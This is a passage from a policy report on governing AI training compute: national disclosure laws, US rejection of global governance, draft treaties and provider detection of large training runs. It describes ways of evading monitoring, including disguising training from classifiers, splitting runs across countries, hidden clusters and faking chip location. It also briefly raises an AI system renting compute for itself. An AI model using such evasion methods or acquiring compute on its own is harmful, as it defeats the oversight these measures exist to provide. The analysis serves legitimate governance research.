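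The worry about losing customers is an argument against a country acting alone, so it supports a common rule or no rule rather than national oversight. One participant told NSTAC that banks' overseas customers had not complained about identity checks because banks elsewhere, especially in Europe, had to follow similar rules. Cloud companies had no comparable rules outside the United States.

### Washington's refusal

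The Trump administration objected more broadly in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies.

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports. The next day the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes as a yearly forum for discussing topics such as safety and how national rules could fit together. The forum is more for discussion than regulation, but Kratsios later criticised it for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

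Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest account of the American position in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He said that central control could become a tool of tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He urged countries to have their own infrastructure, data, models and policies.

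Some of this is persuasive for questions on which countries' values differ, such as what a chatbot may tell a child. It is less persuasive for a count of chips and hours, which is the same in New Delhi and Washington. A country could share that count and still make its own decisions about the model.

Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was slightly more open to international coordination in June. He said the administration was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cybersecurity, physical infrastructure and deepfakes. According to Nextgov, he said it had not yet decided. On 25 June he again rejected a global framework, and also criticised governments that want to build every layer of the technology at home. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he instead offered "innovation sovereignty",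 which would rely on partnerships among market economies. Under this approach, the United States appears to expect other countries to keep using American suppliers.

President Trump repeated the refusal at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that American legislators would regulate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who spoke at the same meeting, wanted international safety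 standards, and that Britain and France also supported international action.

The administration has not applied its principle consistently, since it opposes shared rules but still applies American ones abroad. In New Delhi, Kratsios praised Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, which he said had put partners such as India in a second tier, and promised foreign buyers of American infrastructure that "it's yours". Nine months later, the US rule on remote access required a Malaysian operator to get an American licence before renting a large enough number of its chips to a Chinese company.

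### What countries are doing

The disclosure law that Johari described on 12 November 2026 would make Malaysian data centres report their electricity use as well as their chip imports. The government also wants to know which large cloud companies are behind each site. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the state news agency Bernama, reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects had started operating.

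Electricity use would give officials a rough check on the declared number of chips. If an operator declares thousands of chips but uses hardly any power, the chips may have gone elsewhere. Electricity use cannot give an exact count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that chips have different power ratings, do not always run at full power, and share the building with other equipment. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000. The 38,000 H100s in the running example would draw up to 26.6 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. The same power could run 26,600 B200s, which would be about 60% faster in total. Johari did not say whether operators would have to declare models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

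Within two weeks he had narrowed the plan. The Straits Times reported on 24 November that operators would have to declare only chips subject to US export controls. They would not have to declare a large cluster of other chips, and if the US government changed its list, it would also change what Malaysian law covered. The Digital Ministry expects to introduce its data-centre bill in 2027, if the government approves it.

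Malaysia's plan is therefore a national law designed partly around another country's concerns. This is understandable, because Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA, and needs American chips to continue the projects. But the plan suggests that owning the land under a data centre gives a government less independence than the legal argument implies.

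Norway's approach is closer to general oversight. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that it requires data-centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Officials would learn more about how a site is used from this information than from a count of imported chips, though basic details may not reveal an individual training run.

European plans for "sovereign cloud" concern who owns the machines as well as where they are. In 2023 NSTAC described proposed EU requirements that would reserve the highest level of certification for companies based in the EU or "immune" from foreign laws. An American company's data centre in Germany would presumably fail that test, because the company would still be subject to US law. European governments have also built their own machines. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland owned by a joint European project,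 has 11,912 AI chips made by the American company AMD.

An expert interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought some European organisations already needed to train models as large as GPT-4 on data that could not leave Europe. Sovereign cloud would serve these customers and offer some protection against the CLOUD Act. It would also make it easier for a European reporting law to work without American help, though it would not by itself require anyone to report a training run.

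### What one government can find out

A national regime can start without waiting for a treaty. If Malaysia passes its law, it can demand records from every operator in the country, inspect the buildings and penalise anyone who lies. It can also correct its mistakes without reopening a negotiation.

But national oversight needs people who know what to ask for. On 12 November Johari said that some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them. Six days later he said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants doing so in breach of US rules. Both statements can be true, but they do not suggest that the ministry had a clear picture of what tenants were doing with their chips. It may also lack the necessary legal powers. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* reports that Johari was asked about Speedmatrix, a company alleged to have channelled Nvidia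 chips to Chinese users. He said he could not see which law would apply if it had bought the chips for its own data centres.

Large countries have a version of this problem. Heim and colleagues thought that even the United States would need a central authority within the Commerce Department and probably new legislation. They did not think the Defense Production Act provided for ongoing checks. Powers over foreign customers depended on the president keeping a national emergency in force.

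A small host could reply that it does not have to do all the oversight itself. Malaysia could specialise in facts that are easiest to establish on site, such as how many chips a building contains and who rents them, and leave model testing to countries with more AI researchers. It could also hire outside auditors or borrow specialists. In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios offered partner countries American technical volunteers to help governments use AI in public services. A similar programme could presumably lend people who know how to read a data centre's records.

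This is a good answer to the shortage of staff, though a country worried about American influence might not want American inspectors. It does not help with a run split between two countries, because even the best Malaysian auditors would find only the Malaysian half. Malaysia could lower its reporting threshold so that half a run triggered a report, but it would then receive many more reports on ordinary customers and still not know the run's total compute.

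A country also cannot protect itself from a dangerous model by supervising only its own data centres. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* makes this objection to Kratsios's 2025 speech, citing the example of a pandemic caused by a biological weapon made abroad with AI's help. Supporters of national oversight can reply that a treaty might not prevent such a pandemic either, but a government warned about the model beforehand would have more time to prepare. Only the developer or another country can give it that warning.

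Governments could exchange such information case by case without creating a common regime. Johari has said that US authorities can ask his government to confirm what they need to know about Malaysian data centres. On 1 December, he asked the US side for a list of Nvidia's buyers.

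## The view that a binding treaty with verification is needed

Some researchers conclude that reporting is too weak for rival states, and that they need a binding treaty that limits training and lets each side verify what the other is doing. Malaysia and the United States can ask each other for lists of chips and customers because neither suspects the other of secretly training a dangerous model. The United States and China have less reason to trust each other. If China reported that no Chinese company had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, American officials would want to check, as Chinese officials would if the United States made the same report.

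A government that reports a training run truthfully gives up some information, and one that stops its companies from training larger models could fall behind in a technology with military uses if a rival secretly carries on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the research organisation RAND, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can trust others to do the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would gain from cooperating but neither can risk it. It adds that better ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

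Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that the United States might manage without a treaty if export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. It could then govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while.

### An agency and a chip agreement

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* borrows from two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, sets safeguards for them and helps countries use nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with those safeguards.

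Belfield's equivalent of the IAEA would set standards for large training runs, monitor whether countries followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. His equivalent of the NPT, a "Secure Chips Agreement", would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards. Large training runs would continue, but developers would notify a regulator beforehand, submit a risk assessment and use data centres open to audit.

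Members would start by giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and recording its owner in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from only six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check random entries. Later chips might also reply to a coded signal, and the delay would show roughly where they were.

A country could not easily escape by stockpiling chips, because each generation soon falls behind the next. This gives countries a strong incentive to take part, but the agreement also divides them into those that may have the best chips and those that may not, which is a common complaint about the NPT. Belfield also thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies without China. That version could stop a developer from moving its training run to a country with weak rules, but it would do little about China,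 the rival whose reports the United States is least likely to believe.

A lighter proposal would give the register to an international non-profit organisation. Chip manufacturers would report each new chip to the organisation, buyers and sellers would both confirm sales, and cloud companies would record rentals. To encourage accurate registration, a manufacturer might pay a deposit of around 5% of a chip's price. If the registration was accurate, the organisation would repay the deposit in instalments to whoever owned the chip. If the Canadian developer in the earlier example split its run between two countries, the register would show both rentals. It would still record only who had the chips, not how many operations they performed.

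### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers worry that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

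The draft sets these limits on training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with all training code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |

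The ban would start at a tenth of the compute at which the EU now asks for a notice. The cluster of 38,000 H100s in the earlier example would reach that limit in about 22 hours. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit in mid-2025. They chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

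To enforce the limits, governments would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into a declared and monitored facility. This threshold is far lower than the 758 H100s that trigger the US remote-access rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. An unmonitored owner running them at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers would reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

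Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial number of the chips. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

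A limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to report it. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This may be harder for democracies to accept than the limits on chips.

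### From counting chips to checking tests

Each proposal needs a way of establishing whether countries are telling the truth. The checks build on each other, and they get harder.

First, each country declares its chips and the sites that house them. A government can start now by requiring operators to report this information and comparing their reports with sales records.

Under such a treaty, inspectors would visit sites that hold AI chips, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says such inspections are possible today, though they take a lot of work and do not provide continuous monitoring. Chips that can prove their own location would reduce the number of visits needed. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key inside such a chip could fake its location.

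Next, inspectors need to confirm that nobody is using the declared chips for a forbidden run. One method is for the data centre to list every job its chips have done. Inspectors then verify enough of the list to show that the unverified chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) could not add up to a violation. They might rerun part of a declared job in a separate data centre that both countries trust, to see whether they get the same result. No such data centre exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

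The lower the compute limit, the more of a cluster's time inspectors have to account for. In 90 days, 38,000 H100s provide about 82 million chip-hours. At the 34% utilisation assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 825,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the total. Inspectors would therefore have to account for 99% of the cluster's time to rule out a violation of the draft treaty. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would take up about the whole 90 days and would be much harder to hide in unaccounted time.

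Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering text questions send and receive very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips, but only very slow ones to anything outside it. This would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, their report concentrates on pre-training, and in reinforcement learning a model might still be able to generate its attempts on chips limited in this way.

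*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not need to target individual chips or servers. Inspectors could then compare the resulting record with what the operator had declared. How much ordinary providers can tell from the outside is a separate question, because most are not dealing with a government that is trying to deceive them.

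A treaty might also require safety tests. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the developer tested the same model that it trained or released. Chips with confidential-computing features could run code that both sides have approved, without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Basic versions of this method are close to ready, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The safety tests are also immature, so inspectors might confirm a result without learning much about how dangerous the model is.

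### Tools that exist and tools that do not

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to support these checks. They think that each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and that using several would make cheating harder.

| Method | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Keep a trace of each chip's activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips might need replacing |
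| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power and similar signals | Estimate total computing and compare it with the declared total | Unsolved technical problems; needs trusted clusters for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
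| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Search for violations without the other country's help | Hard for third countries to verify |

The last three could provide some assurance fairly soon, but a state could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that rules on computing in data centres could not be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Independent scientists advising the United Nations found less agreement, with estimates for building verification into hardware ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The optimistic reports also share contributors, since Aaron Scher worked on the treaty draft, the 2024 report with Thiergart and the Oxford report.

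Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, because it would use inspectors where the verification technology is not ready. The inspectors would be at the sites continuously, and if they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This solves the verification problem, but governments might have to shut down many data centres that were doing nothing wrong while they waited for better tools.

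### Secret sites

Inspections of declared sites do not reveal undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure whether one with 1,000 could be found, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, at 34% utilisation, would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks, but would need more than nine years to reach 10^26. Such a site matters if models trained with 10^24 FLOP are dangerous, which Scher and colleagues doubt for models trained with the methods of 2025. The low limit gives inspectors time to find a violation before the model becomes dangerous, provided training methods do not improve too quickly. A state could also spread one training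 run across several small sites.

Supporters of a treaty would mostly look for missing chips rather than hidden buildings. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip when it is made and track it to a declared site. This works less well for chips already sold and for any that China makes in factories closed to inspectors. Scher and colleagues would add surprise inspections and protection for whistleblowers, but acknowledge that it is hard to predict how well these measures would work against a secret state project.

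### Intrusive inspections

A country that lets in foreign inspectors risks losing commercial and military secrets. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Belfield uses both examples to argue that inspectors should visit only the largest clusters and perhaps check only randomly chosen chips, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

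The draft treaty would require much more. A Canadian developer carrying out a training run of 5×10^23 FLOP in Malaysia would have to show all its code and data to the treaty's technical staff and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. The staff could not copy the data without authorisation, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. Military sites could have more automated checks and fewer visitors, though other countries might find this unfair and would worry about what was happening there.

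The usual reply is better technology. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. This is a plausible research goal, but a government deciding today would have to accept inspectors or do without much of the verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, assesses only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that could stop a treaty even if every device worked.

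### Who could lift the limits

Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree on any change in policy, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Either country could therefore keep the limits in place after the other had decided they were no longer necessary. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the limits might include years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse, but leave the details open. A government that was losing the AI race would have an incentive to say the evidence was not yet good enough.

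Canada and Malaysia could join discussions if the council invited them, but could vote only if it admitted them as members. The drafters argue that a small council can act quickly and that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. A country that already objects to following American chip rules might not find a joint American and Chinese veto much better.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

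Critics have said an IAEA for AI would not work because governments do not agree on the danger, software is not a physical material, and the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that safety tests can provide evidence about the danger, and that training needs expensive physical equipment even though the finished model is software. He says many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He considers the IAEA a success, with 178 member states.

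The reply about equipment holds for training, but a finished model is easy to copy, and an inspector can do little once its weights have leaked. Chips also have many harmless uses that look like harmful ones from the outside. How to judge the record of the nuclear institutions depends largely on how much failure is acceptable. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Many people would still call the treaty a success, but Scher and colleagues could not accept a similar result for AI, because they believe a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

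The nuclear institutions also took a long time to build. The IAEA dates from 1957, but its model inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s.

### The United States and China in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Since then, slowing AI development has gained some support within the industry. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could make its reports more believable,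 but American evaluators at American companies would not settle China's doubts.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post in the Substack newsletter amodo, argues that verification technology could let the two countries slow automated AI development without naively trusting each other. On this view, the verification tools would come first and make a treaty easier to reach.

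On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Trump had rejected global control of AI three days before the American announcement, so his administration may be more willing to deal directly with China than through the UN. Direct talks would at least fit the two-member council in the draft treaty. But a channel for discussing incidents does not limit training or give either country a right to inspect the other's data centres.

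Political positions can change after a crisis. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggest that an AI-enabled attack or a near miss could have a similar effect. Governments might then want a treaty long before the verification tools were ready, so there is reason to develop the tools now even if a treaty seems unlikely.

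### Whether provider reports lead to a treaty

Some proposals treat reports from compute providers as an early stage of a treaty. In Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the companies that hold the chips would report their computing totals to their own governments and to a new international agency. Later the hardware would report to the agency directly, and member states would agree on limits. The scientists advising the United Nations describe a less ambitious system that they consider technically feasible. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the provider would verify the notice before supplying the machines.

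Much of the work of overseeing compute providers domestically would carry over to verifying a treaty. Inspectors who want to account for a data centre's chip-hours could start from the provider's billing records, and a government that had learned to check such records at home would be better prepared to check another country's.

The main weakness of provider reporting is that a provider can check its customer but not its own government. If a Chinese company reported to Beijing and Beijing passed the figures to Washington, American officials would still have to trust China's figures. Chinese officials would have the same problem with American figures, and neither country's secret military projects would appear in any commercial provider's records. Among Canada, Malaysia and the United States, exchanging provider reports might achieve most of what a treaty would, at far less cost. Between the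 United States and China, the reports would mainly give inspectors something to check.

Provider reporting could also make a treaty less likely if governments pointed to the reports as proof that they had dealt with the problem, though there is no direct evidence on this for AI. But Scher and colleagues warn that chips become harder to track as more of them spread around the world, so delay is also risky. Malaysia's government does not yet know who is importing its chips, and it would probably miss the 120-day deadline in their proposed treaty unless it started collecting import records beforehand.

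## Can a compute provider tell that a large training run is taking place?

Provider reports, whether to a national regulator or to treaty inspectors, can only contain what the provider can observe. A provider can usually tell whether a customer had enough computing power for a large training run, but it is harder to tell whether the customer carried one out. Most of the evidence on this question comes from small experiments.

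### What a provider holds

Heim and colleagues sort a provider's information into five categories.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
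| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | Normally no | Does not apply |

Billing records are the most dependable evidence because the provider creates them itself. Even a customer that lies about its name cannot use 38,000 chips unless the provider allocates them.

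The categories draw on published privacy policies and six interviews with large and small commercial providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024. According to the interviews, providers often already collect cluster and node measurements to understand customers' jobs and improve their service. Six interviews can show that the practice existed but not how common it was, and these are now almost three years old.

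Providers design their services so that they do not normally inspect or keep a customer's code and data. Their terms generally allow access only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law requires it. A provider therefore usually does not know what model a customer is training, what data the customer is using, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test.

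*Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that American law may similarly give usage figures less privacy protection than encrypted content, because under the third-party doctrine people can lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. The article also finds that the government can probably require providers to disclose routine usage data, but that requiring subjective or burdensome reports may raise First Amendment concerns. Requiring providers to report chip-hours might therefore be easier to defend in court than requiring them to report customers they suspect of training a dangerous model.

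### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks start with the documents and ownership records described earlier. The provider can then compare what the customer says about itself with what the provider observes, such as where staff log in from, their time zone and the language on their devices. If the Canadian developer's staff all logged in from another country, the provider would have reason to ask more questions.

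For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer's owners. These checks would be too expensive to run on every small account, but few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. Egan and Heim add that the checks should confirm the customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system could not rent computing power for itself.

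*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates identity checks as achievable in the near term and straightforward for any single provider. The difficulty is coordination, because a customer that one provider turns away can go to another. Identity checks do not reveal what a customer is running, but they are needed to connect its records at different providers.

### Measuring how much the customer used

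Compute accounting estimates the number of operations behind a customer's bill. There are two ways to do it.

A provider can calculate a theoretical budget by applying the chip-based formula to the machines it has allocated and assuming a utilisation rate. For 38,000 H100s over 90 days, the peak capacity is about 2.9×10^26 FLOP, or about 10^26 FLOP at the 34% utilisation assumed earlier.

An empirical budget uses measurements instead of the assumption. The provider might record how busy each chip was, read the activity counters built into many chips, or track how much data moved in and out of memory. If it cannot see inside the nodes, it can estimate the work done from power use and network traffic. Power use does not rise in direct proportion to the work done, so the provider would have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip.

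The choice of method can determine whether a customer appears to have crossed a legal threshold. If measurements showed that the 38,000 chips ran at 25% of peak speed, the total would be about 7.3×10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold. At 45%, it would be about 1.3×10^26, which is above it. If a reinforcement learning run operated at 10% of peak speed, a provider that assumed 34% for every customer would estimate more than three times the actual total.

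The rental's peak capacity also depends on the number format. With 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, it is nearly 6×10^26 FLOP. The invoice does not show which format the customer used, so a provider that wants an upper bound would have to assume 8-bit, and would then overestimate how much computation many customers did.

Even an accurate empirical budget gives only an upper limit on the size of the customer's largest run, but a low limit can rule out a large run. If a customer's whole bill could not have paid for 10^25 FLOP, the customer did not carry out a training run of that size with that provider. The provider can establish this without knowing what the customer used the compute for.

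### Why both the total and the rate matter

Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate operations per second as well as total operations. Suppose the Canadian developer leaves its provider after 45 days and finishes the run elsewhere. Each provider records a total of about 5×10^25 FLOP, half of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. But each also records about 1.3×10^19 operations per second, enough to reach the threshold in 90 days. A rule that considered this rate could prompt either provider to ask whether the job was part of something larger.

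The rate alone is not enough either. A customer with 5,000 H100s would have a much lower rate but could still reach 10^26 FLOP in a little under two years. A company that uses its chips only to answer questions from millions of users could also have a high rate. To distinguish that company from the Canadian developer, the provider has to find out what kind of work the chips are doing.

### Working out what the machines are doing

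Workload classification relies on physical differences between jobs. When a model answers a question, the chips push data through it in one direction. In training, the chips also work out how each weight should change and then update the weights. This cycle leaves a pattern in the chips' power and memory use.

Large jobs also leave signs in how they use chips and the network. Heim and colleagues expected a leading pre-training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between the chips and little traffic to the internet. A public chatbot, by contrast, would exchange data with the internet all day.

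They describe how a provider could do this. It would first identify which of its hardware could train a leading model efficiently, which for many providers would be a short list. It would then run known jobs on that hardware, record the measurements, and use them to set simple limits or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs into categories. When a customer rented the hardware, the provider would ask what it was for and compare the answer with the classifier's result. Staff would investigate if the two disagreed or the classifier was unsure.

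### How well classification works

The most often cited figure is 95% accuracy, from classifiers trained on data from TX-Gaia, a computing cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs, with records of how busy the processors were, how much memory they used and how hot they ran. Some jobs used several chips, so the dataset contains more than 17,000 chip records.

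Those labelled jobs cover ten neural-network models, so the 95% seems to measure how well a classifier can tell one kind of AI job from another, not whether it can tell training from inference or AI from a weather simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the result as accuracy in identifying AI training, which seems generous.

Heim and colleagues also caution that researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than what a real provider's customers would use. They add that this type of research covers only a few hardware arrangements.

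More recently, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested detection more directly in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier used 30 seconds of readings at a time and separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. When they tested it on a chip model that they had left out of its examples, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised jobs.

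In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier used only changes in the current to separate training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The chip's updates to the model's weights were especially recognisable.

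These good results suggest that training looks different from the outside. But the largest machine in either experiment had eight chips, compared with 38,000 in the running example, and the researchers chose the jobs. Rahman and Tajdari found that training across several chips was easier to detect than training on one, which is encouraging for larger clusters. They also cite a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure cloud that found systematic differences in power use between training and inference. That study concerned energy planning, so it does not include an error rate for a provider trying to identify reportable runs. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would need this kind of detection, but the code is public, so others can check it.

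### False alarms

A detection system with a 5% error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because most large jobs are not reportable. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs in a year and only ten are training runs above the legal threshold. If its system misclassifies 5% of the reportable runs and 5% of the other jobs, it will flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 of the others, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false.

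At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the false alarms would fall to about 30, still three times the number of true ones. In their experiment, about 97% of the classifier's alarms were correct, but more than 60% of the runs were training. The classifier is also designed to detect training of any size, so it would correctly flag legal training runs below the threshold, which might make up many of the 990 other jobs.

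Compute accounting can solve much of this problem. Suppose billing records show that only 60 of the 1,000 jobs had a large enough budget to cross the threshold, including all ten reportable runs. The provider would need to classify only those 60, and a 5% error rate would produce two or three false alarms. It could settle these by asking the customers, but it might still miss one reportable run every couple of years.

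A provider can also observe a job for much longer than the researchers did. A 90-day run contains about 259,000 half-minute periods, so an occasional wrong answer would hardly matter. Longer observation does not help if the classifier was not trained on a certain kind of job and gets it wrong every time.

Rahman and Tajdari note that users of the classifier can make it more or less sensitive. A regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to avoid missing anything, while a provider would prefer not to accuse paying customers. If the law lets the provider choose the setting, the provider will probably make the classifier less sensitive.

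### When customers disguise their use

The figures above are for ordinary jobs. A customer that wants to avoid a report may disguise what its chips are doing, and Heim and colleagues expect the incentive to grow as leading models become more valuable. Both 2026 experiments included disguised training. In the hardest cases, where the disguise was new to the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari detected between 43% and 87% of it. Gargiulo and Kulp detected between 48% and 88%, and at least 98% with an additional check.

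Disguising a training run slowed it by between 28% and 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. If the same were true on a large cluster, the 90-day run would take about four to ten months. The customer would have to rent the cluster for longer, which would appear on its bill and increase its compute budget. It might therefore hide what kind of work it was doing but still draw attention because of how much computing it used.

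Researchers disagree about whether detection or evasion has the advantage. Rahman and Tajdari think detection does, especially on machines with several chips. Scher and Thiergart think classifying jobs from signs such as power use is probably difficult when a state is trying to hide them. They say it may become feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the same machines. The two views are partly about different opponents, since a company renting chips controls only its own software, while a government can control the whole building.

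### Reinforcement learning looks partly like inference

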